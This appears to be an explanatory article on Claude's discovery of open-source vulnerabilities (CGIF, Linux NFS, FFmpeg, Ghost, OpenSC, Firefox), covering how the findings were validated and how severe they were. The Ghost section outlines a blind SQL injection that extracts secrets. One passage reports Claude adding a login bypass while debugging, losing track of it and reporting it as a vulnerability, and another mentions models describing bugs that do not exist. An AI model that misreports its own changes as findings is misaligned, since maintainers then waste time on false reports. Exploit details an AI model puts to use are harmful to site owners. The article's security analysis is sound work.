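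According to the *Cover Sheet for the GIF89a Specification*, an encoder may keep using a full dictionary unchanged and clear it at any time. CGIF clears the dictionary each time it fills up. Someone looking for the bug therefore has to know both how GIF works and how CGIF handles a full dictionary.

### CGIF: a buffer with no room for the clear codes

Before CGIF compresses an image, it sets aside a buffer for the codes, so it needs to calculate in advance how many there could be. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), the company's public record of the bug, gives the calculation. The developers allowed one code for every pixel, one clear code at the start and one end code. They left out the clear codes that CGIF writes each time the dictionary fills. For an image with *P* pixels that fills the dictionary *N* times:

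- space in the buffer: *P* + 2 codes
- codes in the worst case: *P* + 2 + *N*

In February, Carlini and colleagues had described the mistake less precisely, writing that the library assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original. According to the later, more exact account, the developers did allow for an image that doesn't compress at all. Such an image gets much bigger in bytes, because each 8-bit pixel becomes a code of 9 to 12 bits. Over one full dictionary, 3,838 bytes of pixels become about 5,400 bytes of codes. The developers made only a small error in the number of codes.

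The figure of 3,838 comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 4,096 places. The colours and the two special codes take up 258, leaving 3,838. If no pair of neighbouring colours occurs twice, the encoder never finds a match longer than one pixel. Every pixel then needs its own code, and every code adds one entry to the dictionary, so the dictionary is full after about 3,838 pixels.

The developers of SciJava, a collection of open-source software for scientific images, made almost the same calculation for TIFF files. They got 3,837, because TIFF's version of LZW has one fewer usable dictionary entry, the result of an old bug that became part of the format. Their worst-case estimate includes a clear code for every full dictionary, which CGIF's estimate leaves out.

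An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, so CGIF set aside room for 10,002 codes. If no pair repeats, the dictionary fills twice, after about 3,838 and 7,676 pixels. The encoder writes 10,000 codes for the pixels, two for the start and end, and two more clear codes. The total is 10,004, so the encoder writes two codes past the end of the buffer. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, it would write about 260 codes too many.

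A palette of 256 colours allows only 65,536 different pairs, but this doesn't limit the size of such an image. Pairs only have to be different until the next clear code, when the encoder starts a new dictionary and the same pairs can repeat.

Only an extremely unusual image can cause this overflow. Every match longer than one pixel saves at least one code, so a single repeated pair can make up for a clear code. An image can overflow the buffer only if it fills the dictionary more times than it saves codes.

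Even random noise doesn't come close. When the dictionary contains *k* of the 65,536 possible pairs, the next pair has a chance of about *k* in 65,536 of being one of them. Adding up these chances while the dictionary fills gives about 112 matches, against one clear code. The chance that random pixels would fill the dictionary without any match is less than one in 10⁴⁰. This is how three images of 100 by 100 pixels compare:

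| Image | Codes for pixels | Extra clear codes | Start and end codes | Total | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flat colour | 141 | 0 | 2 | 143 | 10,002 |
| Random noise in 256 colours | about 9,740 | 2 | 2 | about 9,745 | 10,002 |
| No pair repeated before a clear code | 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 10,004 | 10,002 |

So although the library's assumption was wrong, hardly any image that people make or that a fuzzer generates would have shown it.

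### Why full coverage could miss the CGIF bug

Carlini's team claimed that tests could reach 100% line and branch coverage of CGIF and still miss this bug. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests have run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of its decisions that have gone both ways in the tests, such as "the dictionary is full" and "the dictionary is not full".

The noise image runs the code for finding a match, adding an entry and clearing a full dictionary. It takes the "full" branch twice and the "not full" branch thousands of times. Coverage of this part of the library could be complete, but the image leaves more than 250 places in the buffer unused, so ASan reports no error.

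The image with no repeated pairs can overflow the buffer without running any new line or taking any new branch, because the overflow depends on how many times the existing ones are run. Line and branch coverage record only whether each line or branch has been run.

For the same reason, coverage feedback doesn't guide a fuzzer toward the overflow. Once the fuzzer has saved one image that fills the dictionary, it doesn't favor an image that uses 9,990 places in the buffer over one that uses 9,745, because both reach the same code. Many of a fuzzer's usual changes, such as copying a block of bytes from one place to another, also add repetition, which makes an overflow less likely.

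Fuzzing could probably have found the bug with different guidance. A developer could tell the fuzzer to keep any input that fills more of the buffer than the last one, so that its inputs get closer to triggering the bug. But the developer would first have to suspect the size of the buffer, and by then it would be easier to check the sum by hand.

Carlini and colleagues write that Claude recognised the problem immediately, and that they were more surprised by how it proved the bug was real. For the proof, Claude had to produce an image whose pixels defeated the compression for long enough. It didn't have to discover anything about LZW, a standard compression method with many public descriptions, but it had to connect a fact about compression with the size of a buffer in one particular library.

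The library's own developer had thought about clear codes without making that connection. In April 2022, the developer opened a request titled "Reduce file size: clear code optimization" on CGIF's *Issues* page. It was about the space that clear codes take up in the finished file.

An attacker would need a way to choose the pixels. Anthropic gives the example of a service that accepts images and converts them to GIF. VIPS, a widely used image-processing library, writes GIFs through CGIF in its *cgifsave.c* file, so outside images can reach the encoder. VIPS includes this file only if it can also reduce a picture's colours to fit a GIF palette. That step may change the pixels, which would make the exact pattern harder to deliver than it was for Claude at CGIF's entry point.

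Anthropic's record of the bug dates its discovery to 18 December 2025. The finding's original label includes "cgif_fuzzer", apparently the name of the entry point, so Claude was working through entry points by mid-December, seven weeks before the announcement. Anthropic sent the report on 19 January, and CGIF released a patch the same day. Malcolm found the fix in version 0.5.1.

Two other details in the record are harder to believe. It lists the discoverer as Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, and the bug as "not yet dynamically reproduced", meaning nobody had triggered it by running the program. But in February, Carlini and colleagues had written that Claude produced a working proof of concept. Anthropic added the bug to its tracker only on 29 March, and the same phrase appears in its record of another bug, so both details may be default text. The February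 account is better evidence of whether the bug had been reproduced, but it doesn't settle which model found it.

### Later bugs in Linux, FFmpeg and formats with checksums

Carlini has since described bugs that people and fuzzers missed for other reasons. One is in the Linux kernel's code for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. A computer can request a lock from the server to keep others from changing part of a file. The request includes a name for the lock's owner, which can be up to 1,024 bytes long. If a second computer requests the same lock, the server rejects the request and includes the owner's name in its reply.

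The server also keeps a copy of its latest reply in case it has to resend it. The buffer for that copy held 112 bytes. The other fields in the refusal take up 32 bytes, according to Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, so with the longest possible name the refusal is 1,056 bytes long and overruns the buffer by 944 bytes.

The 112-byte buffer was probably large enough at first. The developer who added it wrote in the commit message that it could hold the largest reply the server would keep, and that support for locks would follow soon. Lock support made much longer replies possible, but the buffer stayed the same size. Lynch dates the buffer to March 2003, although the commit he reproduces is from 22 September that year. Either date makes it older than Git, which Linux developers now use to record their changes.

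Both computers can follow the rules of NFS and still trigger the bug. A test that simulates only one of them would never cause the refusal, and a test that simulates two would trigger the bug only if the first chose an unusually long name. On Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini said the bug might have been hard to discover because it requires several clients to send messages in the right order. Someone reading the code can follow the name from where the server stores it to where the server copies it, and compare the two sizes.

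Carlini and Lynch did not say how much this code had been fuzzed. The NFS bug is therefore better evidence of what human reviewers missed than of what fuzzers can't find.

The bug in FFmpeg, a free library for handling video, is simpler. It was in the code for H.264, a common video format, and by Carlini's account it had been there since the commit that added H.264 more than 20 years ago. He recalled that triggering it takes exactly 65,535 frames, which is the largest number that fits in 16 bits, so the program was probably storing some count in too few bits. FFmpeg's developers fixed the bug in version 8.1.

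Carlini called this a boring bug. A fuzzer is very unlikely to build an input that makes the program go through the same loop 65,535 times. As with CGIF, coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward one, because the later frames can run the same code as the earlier ones. A reader can see the limit in the source code without running the loop.

Checksums cause a different problem. A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from a message's contents so that the receiver can repeat the calculation and detect damage. When a fuzzer changes a byte elsewhere in the message, the checksum no longer matches, and many programs reject the message before running the code that contains the bug.

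CRC32, a common type of checksum, has about 4.3 billion possible values. A fuzzer guessing at random, 10,000 inputs a second, would need about five days on average to get one checksum right. It would have to start again the next time it changed the message.

Carlini said he had found many bugs in protocols with checksums. Claude can set the checksum aside while it works out the rest of the message, then write a short Python program to calculate the right value. Fuzzing experts can also get past checksums, by having the entry point calculate them or by removing the check from the test copy. But they have to do this separately for each format, while Claude handled checksums as part of an ordinary run.

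### Reading code compared with fuzzing

A fuzzer works forwards from the inputs it has. Claude can start from a line that looks wrong and work backwards to an input that would reach it. It can also use information that has no effect on a running program, such as an old commit message or strcat's reputation for being unsafe. A host of Security Cryptography Whatever said that the model, unlike a fuzzer, has a theory of the code.

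Forming a theory of the code doesn't require extraordinary insight. Carlini estimated that 90% of vulnerability research is matching new code against known kinds of bug. A model that has read a huge amount of public code ought to be good at this. He thought he would still beat the model on a self-contained piece of code about 300 lines long in the same amount of time, but the model had the advantage of being able to read much more code.

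Carlini also said that he had so far understood every bug once the model had written its report, and could explain each one in a page or two. He contrasted this with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played moves no human would have thought of. People could have found these bugs, but not easily. Anyone could have read the faulty code in FFmpeg for two decades, yet the bug went unnoticed. Carlini thought a listener given a one-sentence description of that bug would probably spot it, but he said the description was a very big hint.

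Fuzzing has advantages of its own. A fuzzer runs the real program, so it can trigger bugs in code that looks correct, without anyone having to guess what might be wrong. Each attempt also takes almost no computing power. With one attempt at each, Opus 4.6 failed to reproduce a third of the OSS-Fuzz bugs in CyberGym, and it would presumably have missed more without the bug descriptions it was given.

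It is also unclear how many of the 500 bugs were beyond the reach of fuzzers. The three selected examples make up less than 1% of the total, and some of the others may be ordinary bugs that OSS-Fuzz, which is often slow, would have found eventually. Claude's failed attempts to fuzz GhostScript and OpenSC don't prove much, because a fuzzer that runs for part of one session has far less time than OSS-Fuzz has had.

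Claude also missed bugs, even in the three projects that Anthropic chose as examples. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript*, a later record that credits Mythos Preview, Trail of Bits reports six more security bugs in GhostScript and rates them all high severity. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* covers the low-severity OpenSC overflow, which is separate from the one with strcat. CGIF also had an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too big for the space that holds it. Debian's *CVE 2026 4985* page lists 0.5.3 as the first fixed version in that Linux distribution, so the release that made room for the clear codes still had this bug.

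## How were findings checked before they were reported?

Language models sometimes describe bugs that don't exist, and maintainers were already spending time on such reports when Anthropic began sending its own. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the problem in February and wrote that they had validated every bug extensively before reporting it. Carlini said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that he didn't want to be "the person generating AI slop".

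A candidate from the OSS-Fuzz hunt went through four steps:

1. A script reran Claude's input on a clean copy of the program, compiled with ASan.
2. Claude critiqued the crashes that remained, removed duplicates and re-ranked the rest.
3. A human security researcher confirmed the bug.
4. A researcher wrote a patch, by hand in the first round.

### Real, reachable and serious

Someone checking a bug has to find out whether it is real, whether an attacker could reach it in normal use of the software, and whether it would do serious harm. One piece of evidence is rarely enough to establish all three.

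In the earlier example, a program copies a setting into 32 bytes of memory without checking its length. Suppose the faulty code belongs to a library, and Claude makes it overflow by passing it a 40-byte setting. The bug is real, but an attacker can't trigger it if every application that uses the library rejects settings longer than 20 bytes. If one application does pass the setting on unchecked, an attacker can reach the bug, but it may still do little harm. The setting might come from a file that only the computer's administrator can edit, and anyone who can edit that file already controls the machine.

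The outside firms that Anthropic hired judge separately whether a bug is real and how serious it is. According to Anthropic's record of the OpenSC overflow with the 32-byte buffer, Trail of Bits judged the bug real and rated it low severity.

| Check | Is it real? | Can an attacker reach it? | Is it serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a clean ASan copy | Settles this for memory errors | No answer | No answer |
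| Claude's critique | Catches some mistakes | An opinion | An opinion, useful for sorting |
| Human researcher | Confirms it | Often settles this, by tracing how data gets to the faulty line | A judgement |
| Maintainer | Confirms it | Usually knows best | Usually has the last word |

Maintainers know how people use their software, which an outsider may have to guess. Under its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity.

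### Rerunning the input on a clean copy

The first check is an automatic yes-or-no test that requires no judgement from a person or a model. Security researchers call this kind of test a crash oracle. If ASan also reports an error on the clean copy, the program does misuse memory when it receives that input.

In February, Carlini and colleagues said they focused on memory corruption because this check was easy. By April, they listed four reasons, with easy checking third. The first two were that much critical software is written in C and C++, and that people have audited this software so often that the remaining bugs are a hard test for a model. The fourth was the team's own experience with memory corruption, which made the human checks quicker.

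Checking whether an input crashes the program tests only whether there is a bug, but it does so very reliably. Carlini said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that Mozilla had confirmed all 122 of the crashing inputs Anthropic sent it for Firefox, although only about 22 received CVEs. Anthropic's written accounts give the number of reports as 112, but also describe every one as a real bug.

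The second copy has to be clean because Claude can change the copy it works on. Carlini described how such changes lead to false findings, drawing mostly on his later work on website software, where he called this the most common failure. Early in a session, Claude adds debugging code that happens to let it log in without permission. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session Claude Code repeatedly replaces the older part with a summary. After several rounds, Claude has lost track of its own change, comes across the open login and reports it as a vulnerability. The clean copy doesn't contain the added code, so the attack fails there and the finding is thrown out.

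Rerunning a crashing input on a clean copy can't catch mistakes in an OSS-Fuzz entry point, because the clean copy contains the same entry point. In one case, Claude's input broke out of the quoted text in a JavaScript test program and crashed the code around it. That input would have crashed every other copy too. A rerun also can't detect that an entry point is passing a function data that no real application would pass. ASan correctly reports a memory error in such cases, but the project's users may be in no danger.

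To rule this out, someone has to read the code that leads to the faulty function, or trigger the bug through the real application. Claude triggered the GhostScript bug by making a file that crashes the application, which shows that the bug can affect anyone who opens files from strangers in GhostScript. Carlini and colleagues mentioned no crashing input for OpenSC, so it is hard to tell how they validated that bug.

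Null-pointer reads also pass the test. They are real bugs, but memory address zero normally holds nothing an attacker could use, so Carlini told Claude to ignore them.

Telling the model to ignore null pointer bugs is sensible, but the rule has exceptions. In April, Carlini and colleagues described a bug, found by Mythos Preview, that makes the OpenBSD kernel write to a null pointer. An attacker could use it to crash a machine repeatedly over the network. The team called it the most critical bug the model had found in OpenBSD, but a model that strictly followed the rule might not have reported it.

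The crash oracle can also reject real bugs. Some crashes depend on the timing of two parts of a program that run at once, so an input may crash one copy of the program but not the next. A single rerun could therefore discard a real bug. Anthropic hasn't said how many times it reran each input.

### Duplicates, critique and ranking

Running Claude about 20 times at each entry point must have produced many duplicates. A bug that each run had a 50% chance of finding would turn up in about ten runs. Several entry points can also lead to the same faulty function. Wang and colleagues had to sort through GPT-5's crashes by hand.

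Grouping crashes by the line where they happen gives only a rough count of bugs. Suppose one function miscalculates a length, and three other parts of the program rely on the result. Claude might crash the program in all three places. A script that groups crashes by line would count three bugs, but fixing the one function would stop all three crashes. Two separate mistakes can also cause crashes at the same line, and the script would count them as one. Counting correctly requires understanding the cause of each crash, which is presumably why the team gave this job to Claude and not to a simple script. Anthropic hasn't described how Claude did it.

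Some evidence suggests that duplicates are hard to remove even with more people involved. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the company's published totals fell in November 2026, partly because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. Those totals cover a much larger programme, which also sent some reports without independent human review, so the 500 may have included a smaller share of duplicates.

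Claude also had to prioritize the remaining crashes. An input that makes a program read one byte too far is usually less dangerous than one that lets an attacker choose what the program writes and where. In later tests of its models, Anthropic graded crashes on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control over which instructions the program runs next. It hasn't said whether Claude used the same levels to rank the winter's findings.

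A bug in FFmpeg's code for H.264 video shows why the ranking can't depend only on the type of error. It is probably the bug that Carlini recalled in March as involving 65,535 frames. According to the fuller account that Carlini and colleagues gave in April, the attacker needs a single frame divided into 65,536 slices, which makes FFmpeg write a few bytes outside the memory it has set aside. The bug is real, and anyone who can get a victim to open a video can trigger it. But the team thought an attacker would struggle to do much with those few bytes, and didn't consider the bug critical.

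By April, the team ended each hunt by giving the bug report to a fresh copy of the model and asking it to confirm whether the bug was "real and interesting". The team included "interesting" to exclude bugs that are technically valid but affect almost nobody. The prompt it used over the winter isn't public. In the security product that Anthropic launched on 20 February, Claude also tries to prove or disprove each finding before a person sees it, and each finding comes with a rating of Claude's confidence.

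These checks give people a better list to work from, but Claude's view of whether a bug is reachable or serious is still an opinion. People have limited time and start at the top of the list, so they may never read about a dangerous bug that Claude ranks too low.

### The human check and the patch

Anthropic's own security researchers validated the bugs and wrote the patches in the first round, and outside researchers later helped with both jobs.

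Carlini and colleagues didn't describe what a researcher did with each bug. The best guide is Anthropic's dashboard, which describes the work of the six outside firms that the company later used. The firms reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a real bug and how serious it is, and write the report for the maintainer.

Even then, "valid" is a fairly broad term. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if someone else has already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because the faulty code isn't typically reachable. By November 2026, the firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, including both of these kinds. Anthropic published no definition of "validated" in February, so some of the 500 may have been real bugs that an attacker would have struggled to reach.

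Writing a patch is slow, but it is a further check because the researcher has to work out which line is wrong and why. A file that crashes the program shows only that something is wrong. Carlini said on Security Cryptography Whatever that automatic patching is much harder than automatic bug-finding, since a fix mustn't break anything that users rely on. A maintainer may also reject a reasonable patch because it is in the wrong place for how they like to organise their code. Carlini thought that sending a project 500 machine-written patches would take its developers almost as much time as writing their own. Anthropic was nevertheless trying to automate more of this work.

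Human checking soon became the bottleneck. Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quoted Carlini telling a conference that he had "several hundred crashes" in Linux that he hadn't sent to the kernel's maintainers because he hadn't had time to check them. Lynch could find only five Linux vulnerabilities that Carlini had reported or fixed. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* gave the same account in April 2026. These crashes came after the 500, but they show that Carlini was willing to hold back unchecked findings.

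It is a little unclear how many of the more than 500 flaws people had checked by 5 February. Carlini and colleagues wrote that day that they had validated more than 500 and that their own researchers had checked each bug in the first round, but they didn't say how many bugs that round covered. Axios reported more explicitly that a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher had validated every one, though Anthropic gave Axios the story and was presumably its source. On 20 February, Anthropic wrote of the same bugs that it was still "working through triage and responsible disclosure with maintainers". People may have already confirmed that the bugs were real and still been settling duplicates, severity and the order in which to report them. Alternatively, only the crash oracle may have confirmed some of the bugs, and people may still have been checking those one by one before reporting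 them.

Anthropic hasn't published the figures for the first hunt that could clear this up: how many crashes entered the process, how many each check rejected, and how many hours people spent on each bug. If checking and patching took one working day per bug, 500 bugs would have taken one person about two years. Anthropic also hasn't said how many bugs it gave to two reviewers independently, how often they agreed, or what standard it used for "high severity".

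The rejection rate at the human stage would be especially useful. A rate of only one in 20 would mean that Claude's own sorting was nearly good enough to rely on, while a rate above half would mean that people were responsible for much of the quality of the final list. Carlini and colleagues said they designed the process to reduce false positives. That protects maintainers, but they probably also discarded or set aside some real bugs, and there is no estimate of how many.

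### Ghost: a vulnerability with no crash

Carlini later looked for bugs that don't corrupt memory, which ASan doesn't detect. His best example is a bug in Ghost, an open-source publishing system for websites. He said on Security Cryptography Whatever that the project had never had a critical vulnerability before Opus 4.6 found one.

The bug was an SQL injection. A Ghost website keeps its articles and user accounts in a database and retrieves them with commands written in the language SQL. Ghost lets visitors ask for a list of tags in a particular order, and it copied the tag names they supplied straight into one of these commands. A visitor could therefore send SQL in place of a tag name, and the database would run it. Ghost doesn't crash when this happens, because the database is only carrying out a command.

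Carlini used a second instance of Claude in place of the crash oracle. He gave it the first one's report, saying he had received it from somebody, and asked whether the bug was real and whether Claude could reproduce it. The second instance starts with a clean copy of the software and no memory of the first session, so it can catch a bypass that the first one added. But both instances are the same model, so if Claude misunderstands how some feature of Ghost works, both may make the same mistake.

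The second instance also gives each bug a CVSS score. Carlini called these scores "fake", but he found them good enough for sorting. He goes through the reports with scores of six and above, so he would probably miss a serious bug that Claude scored at four.

Carlini then reproduces the finding himself, because he is "still very paranoid the model is just going to lie to me". Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* shows what this involved for one bug, because it includes his email to Ghost's developers. Anthropic dates the email to 15 February 2026, ten days after the announcement, so this bug isn't one of the 500. Carlini told the developers that a language model had found the bug, and that he had validated it by hand and tried to write a patch. He also said it was different from another Ghost vulnerability with a recent CVE, so they didn't have to check that themselves.

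His main evidence was a pair of requests to a fresh copy of Ghost, identical except that one contained the true condition 1=1 and the other the false condition 1=0. The first got a normal reply and the second got an error, so Ghost was evaluating a condition that a visitor had written, which it should never do.

An attacker can replace that condition with a yes-or-no question about the database, such as whether the administrator's email address is longer than ten characters, and learn the answer from whether an error comes back. Each request answers one question, so seven requests can identify one character out of 128 if each one halves the possibilities. Claude wrote a program that used 2,611 requests to extract the administrator's email address, a scrambled version of the password, and a secret key that gives control of the site. Carlini confirmed that the program worked on his own machine.

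The attack was also easy to attempt, because it needed only a key that Ghost includes in its public web pages. But Carlini had tested it on an installation that used SQLite, a simple database. He warned that an attacker would need a different signal on live sites that use MySQL, and thought that making the database pause would probably provide one.

Anthropic records no rating from an outside firm for this bug, so the only recorded human check before the report went out was by the person who had run the search. The developers, who were the first independent reviewers, acknowledged the report the same day and released a patch the next. Ghost (2026) thanked "Nicholas Carlini using Claude" in its advisory. He had tested version 6.18.2, but OSV's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), a public vulnerability record, lists every version from 3.24.0 to 6.19.0 as affected. Anthropic entered the bug in its public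 ledger twice and merged the two entries only after publishing them.

Experts can agree on all these facts and still disagree about how severe a bug is. Claude scored the bug at 9.1. GitHub scored it at 9.4 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database initially scored it at 7.5 (high). The security company Penligent traced the difference between the two public scores to how GitHub and the database treated integrity (whether an attacker can change data) and availability (whether an attacker can stop the service working).

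The CVSS formula makes the disagreement easy to see. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, without logging in or needing help from a user, gets about 3.89 points for ease of attack. The formula then adds points for impact:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

Here *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the effect is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The total is rounded up to one decimal place.

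| Scored by | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Impact points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | High | None | None | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Claude | High | High | None | 5.18 | 9.1 |
| GitHub | High | High | Low | 5.45 | 9.4 |

Only GitHub's choices in this table come from a published record. The other two rows show the most likely choices behind each score. The security company VulnCheck has criticised Anthropic for leaving such details out of its ledger, which gives ratings without the reasons for them.

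Most of the gap between the scores depends on whether the scorer counts what an attacker can do after the injection. The injection itself only lets an attacker read the database, which suggests a score of 7.5. But the database includes the key that controls the whole site, and counting that next step gives a score of 9 or more. The higher scores look better in hindsight, because attackers later used the flaw in an automated campaign that affected more than 700 domains, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-20787 · Ghost · Ghost* (2026).

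## How many of the findings were serious, and can outsiders check?

In February, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had "found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities". They described three but didn't list the others, and they gave no CVE numbers or links to the fixes, even for the three bugs they said maintainers had patched. They also didn't say what the search cost, what they meant by "high severity", or whether Claude or a person decided each rating.

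The team had a good reason to hold back most of the details. It had only begun reporting the bugs, and a public list of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. But it could safely have published some totals, such as how many projects the bugs affected and how many crashes its reviewers had rejected.

Anthropic has sometimes used weaker wording since then. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote of more than 500 "zero-day vulnerabilities", and on its page advertising *Claude Security*, a bug-finding product, Anthropic cites over 500 "previously unknown vulnerabilities". Neither phrase includes "high-severity", and a bug unknown to its maintainers can still be trivial. Anthropic hasn't withdrawn the original claim, so it may only have been abbreviating.

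### What the first critics said

Soon after the announcement, the technology journalist Dan Goodin asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone had confirmed that the bugs were new and of high severity (*I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim that Claude*). People in the thread soon found what looked like the fixes for GhostScript and OpenSC, but they had no way to check the hundreds of bugs that Anthropic hadn't described.

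The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who posts as GossiTheDog, complained that the announcement lacked CVE numbers and links to the code changes. Another user asked how many bugs Claude had flagged to get to 500, since it could have been 500, 5,000 or five million. The answer matters because the tool is much less useful if a team has to read 10,000 false reports to find 500 real bugs than if it has to read 600, and Anthropic's figure is consistent with either.

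Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It published the figure on the day it released Opus 4.6 and introduced a security product two weeks later. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the work "amazing" in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier, 2026), but several of his readers objected that he was relying on a company's account of its own product. One wrote that any tool would find something in code as old and messy as GhostScript's, and that he would be impressed when an AI tool beat ordinary code checkers on a curated benchmark.

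GhostScript is a better test than this reader suggested, because it has its own entry points in OSS-Fuzz and Claude found a GhostScript bug that the fuzzers hadn't. But he was right that a comparison was missing. Carlini's team published no results from running conventional code checkers on the same projects. They compared Claude with fuzzers, which don't read source code.

One user in Goodin's thread mistakenly accused Anthropic of taking credit for a GhostScript bug that already had a CVE from 2024. Another replied that Claude had used the old fix as a clue to find a place where the same mistake remained. David Chisnall pointed out in the same thread that this technique is old. A tool called Coccinelle can search for code that resembles a known bug, and the OpenBSD project expects anyone who finds a security bug to look for similar ones. Few projects do this because it takes so much human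 time, and Chisnall thought this kind of search was a pretty good use for a language model.

The best-known reply to the sceptics came from Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whose comment Willison (2026) reposted. Ptacek said the vulnerability researchers he talks to "do not think this is a joke". He thought finding vulnerabilities might suit language models better than any other problem in software engineering, because bugs follow patterns, the public record of past bugs is huge, and a model can test a guess and learn from the result. He also asked why Anthropic would fake such results when it had enough money to get real ones.

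*LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, from a blog devoted to scepticism about AI, agreed with much of this. It argued that language models have probably already overtaken expert humans in speed and scale, partly because people find it so hard to review code for security flaws.

Ptacek's argument is a good reason to believe that Claude found many real bugs, but it is little help in judging how many were serious, because a company can report real bugs honestly and still overrate their severity.

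### How serious was the OpenSC bug?

The most specific criticism concerned OpenSC, the smart-card program in which Claude found several strcat calls in a row. A user called reverseics analysed one of Anthropic's examples and concluded that it didn't appear to be a vulnerability. The code used unsafe functions, but reverseics couldn't see how anyone could exploit them. The post calls this the first example, which was GhostScript, but the description fits OpenSC. One of Schneier's readers also found it unclear from the published code how an attack would work.

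The reaction of OpenSC's developers doesn't help Anthropic's case. Malcolm found no CVE for any of the three February bugs, and wondered whether this meant the maintainers disagreed about their importance. Schwartz attributed the code change to "security report harassment". That was a guess about the developers' motives, but Carlini and colleagues could have answered it by publishing an input that crashes the program.

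In a 2023 advisory on Openwall, OpenSC's developers also described a group of similar memory bugs as "high-complexity and low-severity". An attacker could use them only with physical access to the computer while someone was setting up a smart card on it, and would also need a specially made card or USB device.

Carlini has since received credit for another OpenSC bug, in which a crafted card or USB device returns a web address that is too long. Two security companies disagree about its severity. VulnCheck scores it 1 out of 10, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44840 · Opensc · Opensc* (2026) scores it 6.8.

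The higher score, 6.8, comes from the same CVSS formula as the Ghost scores. It assumes the worst possible effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which adds 5.87 points. Ease of attack adds only about 0.91 points, against 3.89 for Ghost, because the attacker has to be physically present. A bug with the same effects that a stranger could exploit over a network would score 9.8, three points higher.

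The score of 1 comes from a newer version of CVSS. It is also based on a different judgement about what an attacker could do with the bug, namely that the attack is hard and has only a small effect. Both scores are below 7.0, where "high" begins.

The February bug has a different fix, so these scores don't apply to it directly. But if exploiting it also requires a malicious card in the victim's reader, a high rating would be hard to justify. It is odd that Anthropic chose this bug as one of three examples from a list of more than 500.

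### What Mozilla made of 112 reports

Firefox is a much better test, because its developer, Mozilla, judged the bugs itself. According to Anti-Abuse's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.6 Helps Uncover 22 Firefox Flaws* (2026), the search took two weeks in January 2026. If that date is right, the team was using a version of Opus 4.6 before its release.

Claude began with Firefox's JavaScript engine, because the team could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser. After 20 minutes it reported a use-after-free bug. One of Anthropic's researchers confirmed it on the latest version of Firefox in a separate virtual machine, and then two more researchers did the same. They sent Mozilla a description and a patch that Claude had written. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program.

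The researchers couldn't check crashes at that rate. After discussing a few more bugs that they had checked by hand, Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Claude went on to search other parts of the browser, and by the end had covered nearly 6,000 C++ files. These were Mozilla's verdicts on the 112 reports:

| Mozilla's verdict | Reports or CVEs | Share of 112 |
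|---|---|---|
| High severity | 14 | 12.5% |
| Moderate severity | 7 | 6% |
| Low severity | 1 | 1% |
| No security CVE | about 90 | 80% |

The shares assume one report for each CVE. On that basis, only about one report in eight led to a high-severity rating. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the 90 or so reports without a CVE as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Firefox 148 fixed most of the bugs they had reported.

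Carlini's spoken figure of 122 crashing inputs may be higher because some reports included more than one input, or he may have misremembered. It makes little difference, because 14 out of 122 is still about 11.5%.

This rate can't be applied to the 500 to conclude that only about 60 were serious, because Mozilla had asked for unsorted crashes, whereas Carlini and colleagues had ranked the February findings and had people validate them. The Firefox result does mean that the sorting had to be good, since 500 bugs chosen only because they crashed a program under ASan would probably include far fewer than 500 high-severity ones.

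The 14 high-severity bugs were still an impressive result for two weeks' work. By Anthropic's count, they equaled almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025, which implies a yearly total of a little over 70. Logan Graham said the team had picked Firefox because experts had studied and fuzzed it for so long.

Mozilla's own accounts support the main points. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, Mozilla wrote that Anthropic had brought it more than a dozen security bugs with reproducible tests, and that Mozilla's engineers had validated them. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) adds that Mozilla then found dozens more vulnerabilities by bringing in its own knowledge of Firefox security. This is some of the best outside evidence that the approach works, although Mozilla didn't say how much of the later success was due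 to Claude rather than its own engineers.

The Firefox bugs also show how much a severity count depends on who does the rating. In April, VulnCheck listed the CVSS scores in the public records for the same 22 CVEs. Eleven were critical (9.0 or more), ten were high and one was medium. Mozilla rated only 14 as high and none as critical, so Anthropic could have claimed 21 serious bugs instead of 14 by reporting only the CVSS scores.

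VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 40 that credited the company's researchers or people working with them. Of these, 28 were in Firefox and the other 12 were in wolfSSL, NGINX, FreeBSD and OpenSSL.

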